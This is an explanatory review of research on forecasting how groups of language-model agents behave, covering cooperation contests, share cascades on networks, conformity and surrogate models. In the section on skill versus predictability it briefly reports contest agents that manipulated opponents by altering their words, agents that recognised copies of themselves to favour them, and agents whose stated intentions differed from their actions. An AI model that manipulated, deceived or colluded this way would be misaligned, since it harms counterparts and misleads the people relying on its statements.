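GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98% of rounds when the instructions were in prose, 97% when they were in a table, and 23% when they were in bullet points. The bullet points were slightly terser than the prose, but the table used nearly the same phrases as the bullet points, so most of the difference seems to come from the layout.

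The effect of the layout also depended on the partner. Replacing the prose with a table hardly affected how GPT-5.2 played against a copy of itself. Against four simple programs, including tit-for-tat and one that always cooperates, the same replacement changed its cooperation by an average of 59 points. Two copies that both start by cooperating may never have a reason to stop, which would hide the layout's effect. A developer who tested the two layouts only in games between copies would have wrongly concluded that they were interchangeable.

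## The Concordia Contest: cooperation with unfamiliar partners

Agents that learn together adapt to one another's habits, and their cooperation can break down when an unfamiliar partner joins them. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of tests for this problem.

Melting Pot divides a social situation into two parts. The substrate is the setting and its rules, such as where apples grow and how quickly they grow back. The background population is the co-players the agent meets there. Developers can train an agent in the substrate for as long as they like, but the agent first meets the background population in the test, so a poor result can't be due to unfamiliar rules.

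The paper gives the example of a self-driving car company that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Melting Pot covers both cases. In a visitor test, the agent joins a group of mostly background players, which shows whether it can pick up their conventions. In a resident test, agents of its kind are the majority, which shows whether their way of cooperating still works when a few strangers join. Another test uses only copies of the same agent, to show what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

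Training agents to cooperate with one another did not reliably prepare them for unfamiliar partners. Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward often did worse in new social situations than agents trained to maximise their own.

### A strike among five workers

The Concordia Contest applied these tests to agents built on language models. In one situation, workers decide whether to strike or keep working. If enough strike, the boss raises everyone's wages, including those of workers who didn't strike.

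Suppose five workers can each earn 10 coins a day for four days. They can strike only on the first day, and strikers earn nothing that day. If at least four strike, the wage rises to 16 coins for the other three days, so each striker ends with 48 coins. If fewer strike, the wage stays at 10, and a striker ends with 30 coins while someone who kept working ends with 40.

The table shows what four invented agents would earn. The strike-breakers are background players who always work.

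| Agent | Resident: four copies and one strike-breaker | Visitor: joins three strikers and one strike-breaker | Visitor: joins four strike-breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always strikes | 48 | 48 | 30 |
| Never strikes | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Promises to strike only after three others have promised | 40 | 48 | 40 |
| Promises at once, but strikes only if three others promise too | 48 | 48 | 40 |

The agent that waits for three promises does well as a visitor because it joins a strike that others have organised. It fails among its own copies because each copy waits for the others to promise first. The agent that always strikes does well among its copies but loses 10 coins when it strikes alone. Their averages over the three tests are almost the same, at 42.7 and 42 coins, so a user could not tell from the averages which agent to put in which group.

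### The 2024 contest

Concordia is software for simulating social situations in text. Each agent describes in ordinary language the action it attempts, and a language model called the game master determines what happens and generates descriptions of what the agents observe. The contest took place in late 2024. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) presented the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025.

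Twenty-five teams submitted final agents. All the agents used the same language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the teams wrote only the scaffold around it. Richer teams therefore could not win by using a stronger model, and differences in the scores come from the scaffolds.

The contest used five kinds of situation. Besides the strike, agents haggled over fruit, agreed on a pub to visit with friends, negotiated an alliance between two villages threatened by raiders, and played games such as the prisoner's dilemma on a reality show. Teams could practise on public versions of all five. The organisers then tested the agents on 14 held-out scenarios of the same five kinds, with different co-players, times, places and numbers of players.

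Agents scored 0.426 on average, on a scale where 0 is the lowest score theoretically possible in each scenario and 1 is the highest. The scale measures how well agents did rather than how often they cooperated. Results varied widely between scenarios, and in one the average approached 0.9.

The organisers also entered their own agent, the "rational agent", as a baseline. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* page, 15 submissions beat the best preset agent. Smith and colleagues found that only five beat the rational agent by a statistically significant margin.

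In the final round, the five leading entries and the rational agent played with one another, which tested fairly directly whether success with one set of partners predicts success with another. The entry that had led the first stage came last of the six on Elo, a rating system from chess based on wins and losses. The winner had previously been fourth. Other ranking methods put the early leader fourth in the final but gave the same top three.

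Only 26 Elo points separated the top five entries in the first stage, which implies that the first would beat the fifth about 54% of the time. The first-stage ranking was therefore not a strong predictor of later results, which makes the upset less surprising.

### Demands tagged in advance

Before the contest, the organisers tagged each situation with the skills they expected it to require. The eight tags included negotiation, persuasion, coordination and following conventions. They tagged the strike with persuasion, calculation and discouraging antisocial behaviour, since workers have to win over their colleagues, work out the payoffs and pressure strike-breakers. Tagging in advance prevented the organisers from choosing explanations to fit the results.

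Five of the tags (persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour) each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the scenarios test the intended skills.

However, with only five kinds of situation, it is hard to separate a skill from the setting where it appears. In the paper's description, only the pub is tagged with coordination, and only the reality show with following conventions. Agents might do badly in the pub because they coordinate poorly, or because the game master handles sudden pub closures confusingly.

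### From demands to a forecast

Smith and colleagues used Measurement Layouts, statistical models that compare what a task demands with what a system can do, to forecast scores from the tags. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023), which introduced them, gives the example of a memory task that requires more memory when there are more objects to remember. A researcher can estimate a system's memory from its results on some tasks and then forecast its results on others.

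Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, set out a version for social skills, which they fitted to results from an earlier contest based on Melting Pot. In this version, a demand is either present or absent. They kept seven demands, including reciprocity, forgiveness and following conventions, and calculated the expected score as:

expected score = λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ₇

When demand j is present, λⱼ is the agent's ability to meet it, a number between 0 and 1. When it is absent, λⱼ is the agent's "base chance", a single number for how well the agent does when it doesn't need the skill. Because the model multiplies these numbers, one weak ability lowers the expected score however strong the others are. The researchers started with broad assumptions about each agent's abilities and used Bayesian inference to find the values that best explained its scores.

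The table applies the formula to the estimates for two of the entries.

| Entry | Ability to reciprocate | Base chance | Expected score with no demands | Expected score when only reciprocity is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of Team 1's | 0.416 | 0.837 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| One of Team 4's | 0.820 | 0.811 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Team 1's entry does better than Team 4's when a scenario demands none of the seven skills, but needing to reciprocate halves Team 1's expected score and barely changes Team 4's. A ranking by average score would therefore depend on how many scenarios of each kind the organisers happened to include.

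This problem occurred in the Melting Pot contest. The highest-scoring entries tended to have a high base chance, while some lower-scoring ones were better at reciprocating and following conventions. The winner used handwritten rules for particular substrates. Tešić and colleagues suggest that some leading teams may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation didn't matter.

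In the Concordia Contest, the best agents differed most clearly from the rational agent in their estimated ability to persuade. The lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

### How much the forecasts improved on an average

Smith and colleagues divided the Concordia scores into a training set and a test set. They fitted each agent's profile to the training set, using the tags associated with lower scores, the kind of situation, and whether the agent was a resident or a visitor. They then forecast the test scores. The baseline forecast was always the agent's average training score.

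The forecasts generally beat this baseline, although for some agents every method did worse than the average. Measurement Layouts were about as accurate as linear regression and less accurate than XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. However, their forecasts were easier to interpret because the method estimates agents' abilities.

The paper charts the gain for each agent but does not state an average. It measures the gain with R², which is roughly the share of the baseline's squared error that a forecast eliminates:

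R² = 1 − (squared error of the forecast ÷ squared error of the baseline)

Smith and colleagues published ability profiles only for agents with an R² of at least 0.35. At that threshold, the forecast's typical error is about 19% smaller than the baseline's, for example 0.16 instead of 0.20. The improvement is useful but modest, and it describes agents selected because their forecasts worked. Tešić and colleagues used a lower threshold of 0.25, where the error is about 13% smaller.

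### The forecasts were not tested on new partners

The value of these gains depends on which scores the researchers held out. Smith and colleagues do not say whether they held out whole scenarios, particular co-players or just some of the runs. Tešić and colleagues report that, in the Melting Pot data, most entries played each of 51 scenarios 80 times. The researchers averaged the runs in groups of five, which gave 16 scores per scenario and 816 in all, then used 653 for training and 163 for testing.

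Dividing individual scores in this way normally puts some from each scenario in both sets, so the forecaster has to predict more runs of a scenario that the agent has already played with the same co-players. This doesn't test whether the forecasts hold for unfamiliar partners, which the contest was designed to test in the agents.

It also makes the agent's overall average too easy to beat. A scenario's demands don't change between runs, so a forecast based only on them doesn't either. The agent's average score in that scenario would usually predict its results at least as well, without any estimate of its abilities. Beating the overall average shows that agents do better in some scenarios than in others and that the tags capture part of the difference.

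The problem would be at least as serious if the Concordia scores were divided in the same way. The eight tags, the five kinds of situation and the agent's role provide up to 14 labels for only 14 scenarios, so a model can come close to identifying each scenario and reproducing its average score.

A stricter test would leave out every scenario with a particular group of co-players, and its baseline would be the agent's average in the same kind of situation.

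### Skill at cooperating is not predictability

In Affonso's games, GPT-5 Nano cooperated poorly but was easy to predict. In the invented example, the same is true of the agent that never strikes, which earns 40 coins in all three tests. The best agent in that table is harder to predict because its actions depend on what the others promise.

R² can also make a predictable agent look unpredictable. If an agent scores 0.40 in every scenario, its average is a perfect forecast, and no ability profile can improve on it. The agents that passed the 0.35 threshold had scores that varied with the demands in a way the model could detect, but they were not necessarily the agents a user could forecast most accurately.

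The models also forecast scores rather than actions, and a high score alone does not show how an agent got it. The organisers tried to design scenarios in which agents could do well only by cooperating, but if four of the five workers strike, the fifth can stay at work and earn 58 coins, more than any striker earns. One contestant described an agent that selectively repeated and altered what its opponents had said to manipulate their reasoning. Another built an agent that could detect copies of itself in order to cooperate with them. Such an agent might do well in resident tests and still treat strangers badly.

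Measuring what happens to the co-players would show some of this. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) recommends checking whether the background players earn less after the new agents arrive and whether any gains or losses are shared fairly. A company choosing an agent to deal with its suppliers would want to know both this and how much the agent earns.

Contestants often found that Concordia agents, too, said one thing in conversation and then did another. Smith and colleagues used a language model to compare each agent's code with its behaviour, and also found differences between the intended strategy and what the agent did. Unlike the programs that Willis and colleagues studied, a Concordia scaffold passes the decision to a language model, so reading the code in advance gives a much weaker guarantee of how the agent will behave.

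### A small model and simulated partners

Several contestants said that their agents scored much higher in the development phase than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest that the designers may have overfitted these agents, tuning them too closely to the practice scenarios. If so, even new versions of familiar situations were enough to lower their scores. But contestants also complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model partway through, which may account for some of the drop.

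Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, and it sometimes produced irrelevant text, so a low score may reflect limited ability rather than a disposition not to cooperate. The average of 0.426 is also weak evidence of how agents built on the leading models of late 2026 would do. Those agents might score much higher, and their mistakes might follow a different pattern.

The co-players were simulated too. The organisers designed the background players to follow recognisable patterns of human behaviour, such as stubbornness, naive generosity and cooperating only when others do. Such players make good controlled tests, but people can change their minds, hold grudges from earlier meetings or notice that they are dealing with a machine. Experiments with human partners are needed to find out whether success with simulated strangers carries over.

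Researchers have since reused parts of the contest's method for other purposes. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) uses Concordia, again with Gemma 2, to simulate psychology experiments. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* uses Measurement Layouts to estimate agents' capabilities from the test items they pass and fail. Neither paper repeats the contest with stronger models.

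*CoopEval* (2026) is closer to the contest's original question. It tests language-model agents in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, under different arrangements meant to sustain cooperation. In one arrangement, an agent meets new co-players every round but can see their past behaviour, much as a buyer in an online marketplace can read reviews of an unfamiliar seller. The agent's behaviour towards a stranger then depends partly on the stranger's record, so a forecaster would need that record too.

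## Forecasting how posts spread among AI agents from tests of one agent

The Concordia agents met only a few partners at a time. On a social network, thousands of agents may react to one another, and whether a post reaches most of them depends on a long chain of reactions. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) tried to forecast the outcome by testing a single agent. Researchers can ask a language model the same question hundreds of times. They can rarely test a person this way, and usually have to infer people's responses from records of what those people did.

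### One agent's response to its contacts

Baumann and Starnini built networks of 1,000 agents, each a copy of Mistral 7B, a small open model. In the prompt, they told each agent that it was a social media user trying to maximise engagement. They then showed it a post, stated how many of the accounts it followed supported the post, and asked it to answer YES or NO to resharing the post. The four posts were short political statements about migration, the police and guns.

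A cascade starts when some randomly chosen "seed" agents share the post. Whenever another of an agent's contacts shares it, the agent gets the question again with the new count but no memory of its earlier answers. Agents cannot undo a share, but those that declined may still share later. The cascade ends when a round produces no new sharers.

To forecast these cascades, the researchers measured a response function, f(m, k), which is the probability that an agent with k contacts says YES when m of them have shared the post. They asked the question 200 times for each combination of post, m and k, and recorded the share of YES answers. The table gives some of the results.

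| Post | Chance of sharing when 1 of 2 contacts has | When 1 of 3 contacts has | Fraction of 20 contacts needed for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Migration must be limited." | 41% | 20% | 29% |
| "Migration must be stopped." | 4% | 2% | 34% |
| "The police should be defunded." | 69% | 23% | 32% |
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 100% | 82% | 28% |

The wording of the post matters a great deal to agents with two or three contacts and much less to agents with 20.

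### Why the fraction of contacts is not enough

When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had shared it, the agent did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The fraction was the same in both cases, so these results don't fit the many models of contagion that assume people act once a certain fraction of their contacts have acted.

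The fraction is 20% for both agents, so a rule that uses only the fraction gives them the same probability. For the post with the largest gap, the true probabilities are at least 93 percentage points apart, so any single prediction will be wrong by at least 46 points for one of the agents. Collecting more data would not help, because the rule would still give both agents the same probability.

A rule based only on how many contacts have shared a post also fails. Agents with 20 contacts had an even chance of sharing once about six or seven of them had shared, while agents with 152 contacts needed about 12 to 18.

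### From single decisions to a final probability

The response function gives the chance that an agent says YES when asked once, but an agent may be asked several times. Suppose an agent has three contacts, and its chance of saying YES is 20% after one has shared the post, 50% after two have and 90% after all three have.

The agent declines the first time with probability 0.8. It declines both of the first two times with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and all three times with probability 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. The chance that it has shared the post is therefore 20% after one contact shares, 60% after two and 96% after three. In general:

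F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

F(m, k) is the probability that an agent has shared by the time m of its k contacts have. Multiplying the probabilities is correct because an agent without memory makes each decision independently. An agent that remembered declining might stick to its answer, and the formula would overestimate its chance of sharing.

Repetition has a large effect on agents with many contacts. If an agent had a 5% chance of answering YES every time it was asked, it would have a 10% chance of sharing after two questions and a 64% chance after 20.

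### Mean-field theory and tipping points

The remaining step is to get from one agent to the whole network. Mean-field theory does this without following each agent, by calculating the probability that a typical contact ends up sharing the post. That probability depends on how likely the contact's own contacts are to share it. Since those are typical contacts too, the same unknown probability appears on both sides of an equation.

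Suppose every agent has four contacts and shares a post once at least two of them have. Let s be the share of agents that are seeds and q the probability that a contact ends up sharing. A contact shares if it is a seed or if at least two of its other three contacts share:

q = s + (1 − s)(3q² − 2q³)

If 10% of agents are seeds, substituting q = 0.1 into the right-hand side gives 0.125. Substituting 0.125 gives 0.139, and repeating this brings q to 0.167, at which point about 22% of all agents share the post. If 12% are seeds, q rises to 1 and every agent shares it. The tipping point is where one ninth of agents, or 11.1%, are seeds.

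The version that Baumann and Starnini used allows for different numbers of contacts and for agents that respond with some probability:

q = s + (1 − s) Σ wₖ A(k, q)

Here wₖ is the probability that a contact has k contacts of its own. Well-connected agents get more weight because an agent with 100 contacts is ten times as likely to be another agent's contact as an agent with 10. A(k, q) is the average of F(m, k) when each of the contact's other k − 1 contacts shares with probability q. Once the forecaster has found q, a similar average over all k contacts gives the final share of agents that spread the post.

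The theory assumes that an agent's contacts are rarely connected to one another. This was nearly true of the simulated networks, but the theory is less accurate for networks like human friendship networks, where a person's friends often know each other.

### The forecasts and the simulated cascades

The researchers used three kinds of network. In two, agents had random connections, averaging two contacts per agent in one and five in the other. In the third, most agents had three to five contacts, but a few "hubs" had many more, up to 155. The researchers ran 100 cascades for each combination of network, post and share of seeds, and the language model made every decision. They defined the tipping point as the share of seeds at which a cascade reaches half of the agents.

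The table compares the mean-field forecasts with the simulations for the two denser networks. It shows the lowest and highest tipping points among the four posts.

| Network | Lowest, forecast | Lowest, observed | Highest, forecast | Highest, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average of five contacts | 5.8% | 5.9% | 21.1% | 20.6% |
| With hubs | 4.4% | 5.6% | 13.3% | 14.7% |

These forecasts are within 1.4 percentage points of the observed values. Baumann and Starnini attribute the theory's lower accuracy on the network with hubs to that network's limited size. On the sparse random network, the theory correctly predicted that only the gun post's cascades would suddenly jump in size. It predicted a tipping point at 1.6% of agents as seeds, compared with about 3% in the simulations, although the smallest share tested with the language model was 2%.

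The forecasts were worst for the post about the police, which spread somewhat earlier than predicted. The researchers do not explain why, but sampling error may be part of the reason. A probability estimated from 200 answers can be wrong by several percentage points, and such errors affect the forecast most near a tipping point.

They also made simpler forecasts that ignored how many contacts an agent had. The table shows how far these were from the full forecast, in percentage points of the final cascade size, averaged over the 12 combinations of post and network.

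| Response given to every agent | Average gap from the full forecast |
|---|---|
| Average by fraction, with each number of contacts weighted equally | 14.0 |
| Average by fraction, weighted by how many agents have that number | 9.0 |
| Average by fraction, weighted by how often a contact has that number | 7.6 |
| Response of an agent with 155 contacts, by fraction | 34.0 |
| Response of an agent with 155 contacts, by number | 45.1 |

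The equally weighted average did worst on the network with hubs. Agents with at least ten contacts made up 11% of that network but received 94% of the weight in the average. Because these agents respond to smaller fractions of their contacts, the forecast was that every post would reach half the network starting from 1% of agents or fewer.

Choosing better weights removes almost half of the average gap, so the equally weighted average is a rather weak baseline. The table also measures distance from the full forecast instead of from what the agents did, and these two distances can lead to different conclusions. For the police post on both random networks, the simulations were closer to the equally weighted average than to the full forecast.

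### How demanding the test was

Baumann and Starnini say that the agreement is expected. The agents saw the same prompt in the simulations as in the measurements, and their answers could depend only on the post and the two numbers, so drawing random answers with the measured probabilities should reproduce their behaviour. The test mainly confirms that the mathematics works and that the measurements left out nothing important. The failure of the simpler forecasts is more informative because it shows that a reasonable-looking test of one agent can leave out something that determines what the group does.

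The researchers tested their forecasts on group behaviour they had not used to make them, but with the same model, prompt and posts. Forecasting how a new post would spread would require measuring the response to it first, since "limited" and "stopped" produced very different results. The researchers used one small model and one prompt, and no people took part. Agents in use would also see who had shared a post and what they had said about it, and might remember earlier conversations. Baumann and Starnini suggest adding such details to the measurements one at a time until the forecasts match the simulations again.

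The measurements took about two million queries per post to cover agents with up to 155 contacts. A full simulation on the network with hubs needs at most about 6,000, because each agent is queried at most once per contact. The measurements therefore use as many queries as more than 300 full simulations, and are worthwhile only if the forecaster wants to study many networks or starting conditions. Measurements for the random networks would take only 34,200 queries, because those networks have no hubs and none of their agents had more than 18 contacts.

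A forecaster also has to know which agents are connected to each other. These connections change as accounts come and go, and agents may communicate through channels that nobody planned.

### Majority-following and group size

Earlier researchers had made similar forecasts for groups in which every agent sees all the others. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, asked agents to choose between two opinions with no reason to prefer either. They described the response with a single number, β, which they call the majority force:

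P = ½[1 + tanh(βd)]

P is the probability that an agent chooses an opinion, and d is the share of agents who hold it minus the share who hold the other opinion. If 60% of the group hold an opinion, d is 0.2. An agent with a β of 1 then chooses that opinion 60% of the time, and one with a β of 3 chooses it 77%.

The theory predicts that a group will agree quickly only if β exceeds about half the natural logarithm of the group's size. This threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also falls as the group grows, so each has a size beyond which agreement becomes very slow. The predicted limits were about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. In simulations, the time to reach agreement rose steeply near the predicted limits for Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o. GPT-4 Turbo still reached agreement with 1,000 agents, but the researchers ran that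 test only once.

Baumann and Starnini consider their results consistent with these, but the two effects are different. A smaller β makes agents follow any majority less closely, but they are still undecided when the group is evenly split. In the social network, the point at which agents were undecided moved, so those with more contacts could be persuaded by a smaller fraction of them. A correction for group size that works in one setting may therefore be wrong in the other.

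Agents often do have a preference. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) added a term for this preference and tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. Their theory predicts when a group can get stuck with an opinion that its members would not choose from an even start. To check this, they started groups with 95% of agents holding the less preferred opinion, using 20 pairs for each model. The theory correctly distinguished the pairs where groups kept that opinion from those where they returned to the preferred one.

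The researchers also forecast how many stubborn agents, which never change their opinion, it would take to change a group's majority opinion. The observed numbers clustered around the forecasts. In one example, 35 stubborn agents changed the majority opinion in a group of 50 others about how to classify gender, and the change lasted after the researchers removed the stubborn agents. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect. Testing each agent separately would not reveal which opinion a group held, because that can depend on which agents used to be in it.

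### Conventions among agents with memory

A test of one agent can also mislead if the agent has no history when it is tested. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired agents at random and rewarded them for choosing the same letter. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. Groups of 24 settled on a shared letter, usually within 15 rounds, much as a standard mathematical model of conventions predicted.

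The same model wrongly predicted that every letter was equally likely to win. With two letters to choose from, Q and M, agents showed no clear preference in their first choice, yet groups favoured one letter. The preference appeared only after agents had some history. After one pair of failed encounters, Llama 3.1 70B chose M 85% of the time. When the researchers swapped the letters in that history, it chose Q only 45% of the time.

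Predictions about tipping points were also poor. Theoretical models suggested that a committed minority of 10–40% could overturn a convention, and experiments with people had found a threshold of 25%. Among the AI agents, the threshold ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had adopted. Critics argued that the results could reflect what the models had learned in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds that this overlooks the group preferences and the tipping points. The dispute matters less for forecasting, because neither the group preferences nor the tipping points were visible in an agent's first choice.

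Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* by measuring responses to all 1,365 possible memories in a similar game with two words. They then simulated much larger groups with surrogate models, which draw choices from the measured probabilities. Where they also ran the language models directly, the two sets of results agreed closely.

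Chance mattered less as groups grew. For one pair of words, GPT-4o groups settled on the favoured word in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and 100% with 1,000. A large group can therefore be easier to forecast than a small one, provided the forecaster has measured how agents respond to their history. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words.

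In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed the same surrogate models on networks. In 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word won most runs on every kind of network. But the size of the committed minority needed to overturn a convention depended heavily on its members' positions. On the network with the most hubs, the median was 3% of agents if they occupied the hubs, 16% if their positions were random and 35% if they had few contacts. The researchers did not run the language models themselves on the networks, so these results are forecasts for language-model agents.

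### Predicting when a social mechanism stops working

Some social mechanisms fail in large groups because information no longer reaches the agents who need it. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) forecasts such failures by multiplying how often information reaches a decision by how much it changes that decision. In one simulation with simple programmed agents, victims of bad behaviour told four others about it. As the population grew a hundredfold, the share of decisions that this gossip could inform fell from 75% to 1.3%. With a public record, the share stayed near 93%.

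The same thing happened with language-model agents. In a group of eight, gossip led to ten punishments. In a group of 64, no gossip reached the agents in any of 945 decisions, although they would have responded to it.

Wu and Xiao recorded their predictions before running the tests, and the results were mixed. They correctly predicted all 20 values in a test on other researchers' software for cooperation games, but that software is deterministic, so this mainly checks their calculations. For another published model, they correctly predicted the kind of decline but predicted it at a population 2 to 2.5 times too small. They also predicted how two language models would respond as the stated population grew. One stayed within 20 percentage points of the forecast at both sizes they used to check it. They expected the other to respond the same way at every size, but it failed every test they had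 set for this.

The second failure came from the prompt's wording. The researchers detected no effect of population size when a prompt gave only the number of agents who had reported a partner's bad behaviour, but they did when it also gave the percentage. Baumann and Starnini's prompt gave two numbers, such as "20 out of 100", so a platform that displayed "20%" might produce different cascades.

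Measurements can also become outdated quickly. In Wu and Xiao's tests, how often one model gave to a partner it knew nothing about rose from about 60% to 93% within days, though the model's name stayed the same. The direction of an effect, such as whether a bad report reduced giving, was usually more stable. But near a tipping point, a forecaster also needs accurate probabilities, and would have to measure them again shortly before relying on the forecast.

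## Forecasting group opinion: when better individual predictions help

In Baumann and Starnini's cascades, an agent's choice could depend only on the post and two numbers. Agents that argue in writing and can change their minds repeatedly are harder to describe with a few measurements, so a forecaster has to decide which information to keep. Extra information often improves predictions of what each agent will do next, but it doesn't always improve forecasts of the group's opinion.

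### 9,600 simulated discussions

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of 32 agents discussing questions with two possible answers. The questions were 40 competition maths problems and 20 political statements, such as "Mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy". All the agents in a group used the same model: GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3n E4B, Qwen 3.5 9B or Llama 3.1 8B. For political statements, each agent took on the profile of a real survey participant. For maths problems, each saw the worked solution to a different problem.

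A network connected the agents through friendly and unfriendly ties. In each of eight rounds, an agent read its contacts' latest messages, sorted by whether it tended to agree or disagree with the source. It then answered the question five times. The researchers took the majority answer as its opinion, and the agent wrote two sentences defending that opinion to its contacts. Agents did not remember earlier rounds. With ten networks and four repeats of each combination, this produced 9,600 runs.

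Groups often moved away from their initial opinions. On a balanced set of political statements, the share of Gemma groups that leaned right rose from 75% to 96%. On maths problems, groups switched from the wrong answer to the correct one more often than the reverse. An opinion poll at the start would therefore have missed much of this change.

The setting is narrow. The agents had to choose between two answers by gut reaction, without reasoning. All four models are small or old by late 2026. The researchers kept only questions on which a model's answers varied, because a group that agrees from the start leaves little to forecast. No people took part, and El and colleagues warn against assuming that human opinions change in the same way.

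### A rule tested on new networks

El and colleagues adapted the Ising model, which physicists use to describe magnets whose atoms tend to align with their neighbours. In a simplified form, their rule is:

P = σ(aF + bU + g)

P is the probability that an agent chooses the answer coded +1 rather than the one coded −1. F is the sum of its friendly contacts' opinions, U is the same sum for unfriendly contacts, and g is the agent's own leaning, estimated from its persona and the question. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The researchers estimated that friendly contacts had much more influence than unfriendly ones. In six of the eight combinations of model and question type, b, the weight on U, was positive, so agents moved towards even contacts they supposedly disagreed with.

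The researchers fitted the rule to half of the questions, using random networks, and tested it on the other half. For GPT-4o mini, they also tested it on three types of network not used for fitting. They scored it by balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to agents that change their minds and agents that don't, and equal weight to the two answers. On this measure, always predicting that agents will keep their opinions scores 50% when the task is to predict the next opinion.

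The table shows the results for maths problems. The rule forecast the whole discussion by starting from the agents' initial opinions and generating all eight rounds itself. The last column gives the result of a simpler rule that replaces the contacts' opinions with the group average.

| Network | Next opinion | Whole discussion | Whole discussion, from group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random networks | 85.0% | 65.9% | 55.5% |
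| Networks with repetitive patterns of ties | 97.8% | 80.7% | 60.5% |
| Square grid | 94.7% | 70.9% | 60.1% |
| Triangular grid | 88.1% | 59.7% | 56.9% |

The rule transferred well when it predicted only the next opinion. It was much less accurate over the whole discussion, where it beat the simpler rule by less than three points on the triangular grid. Results were better for political statements, with accuracy over the whole discussion ranging from 73.2% to 89.3%.

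In some of El and colleagues' other results, predicting individual steps more accurately did not mean predicting whole discussions more accurately. They tested a group of 64 agents, half using GPT-5.6 and half using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On maths problems, the network rule predicted the next opinion better than the group-average rule (80.0% against 75.0%) but did worse over the whole discussion (67.4% against 70.9%). This test used a single network and one run per question, so the reversal could be due to chance.

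Individual runs are also unpredictable, because groups with identical personas, ties and questions often ended differently. El and colleagues therefore checked whether their rule reproduced how often each outcome occurred, such as a majority switching sides. On average, the simulated frequencies were within about three percentage points of the real ones for maths problems and five for political statements.

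### Cheap substitutes for agents

The main appeal of surrogate models, small statistical models that stand in for agents, is that they are cheaper and faster to run. Running a thousand language-model agents once can cost tens of dollars and take tens of hours (Itkin, 2026, *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*), while a surrogate fitted to a few hundred or a few thousand answers can simulate a large group on a laptop.

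Itkin argues that the group average is enough when every agent reacts to the same publicly reported number, such as the inflation rate. Random differences between agents largely cancel out, and the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the group's size. When agents react to their own neighbours, averaging discards information that affects their choices, and a larger group may not reduce the error.

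Small errors can also accumulate, because a surrogate that runs by itself uses its own mistaken predictions as the starting point for the next round. Suppose each round adds an error of at most ε, and the surrogate multiplies any existing error by at most L. After T rounds, the error is at most:

ε(Lᵀ − 1)/(L − 1)

When L is 1, the formula becomes εT. With an ε of 0.02 and eight rounds, the limit is 0.04 if L is 0.5, 0.16 if L is 1, and 0.99 if L is 1.5. Groups in which agents readily follow one another may have an L above 1 when opinion is evenly divided, because a slight lead for one side attracts more agents to it.

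### Testing individual and group forecasts separately

*Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) uses El and colleagues' data to test whether surrogates that predict individuals better also forecast groups better. Itkin discarded 145 runs with inconsistent records, leaving 9,455.

All the main surrogates used an agent's current opinion, its initial opinion, the round number and the group's average opinion. One version used only these inputs. Another also used the number of friendly and unfriendly contacts the agent had and those contacts' current opinions. A third added the opinions of the agent and its contacts in the previous two rounds. None of them used the questions, the personas or the messages.

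To test individual prediction, Itkin gave each surrogate the recorded opinions up to a certain round and scored its forecast of each agent's next opinion by log loss. To test group prediction, Itkin gave the surrogate only the initial opinions and had it generate the remaining eight rounds, 200 times for each starting point. Itkin then compared the average opinion in these simulations with the average in the real runs, on a scale from −1 to 1.

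The 16 settings combined four models, two types of question, and two choices of what to hold out. Half of the settings held out 18 questions. The other half held out the same questions and also tested the surrogates on grids with only friendly ties, after fitting them on networks with both kinds of tie. The table shows the average improvements, with 95% intervals for the group forecasts.

| Information added | Held out | Reduction in log loss per decision | Reduction in group error |
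|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' opinions | Questions | 0.152 | 0.032 (0.019 to 0.047) |
| Neighbours' opinions | Questions and networks | 0.141 | 0.024 (−0.006 to 0.056) |
| Past opinions | Questions | 0.012 | −0.001 (−0.007 to 0.005) |
| Past opinions | Questions and networks | 0.010 | 0.008 (−0.004 to 0.019) |

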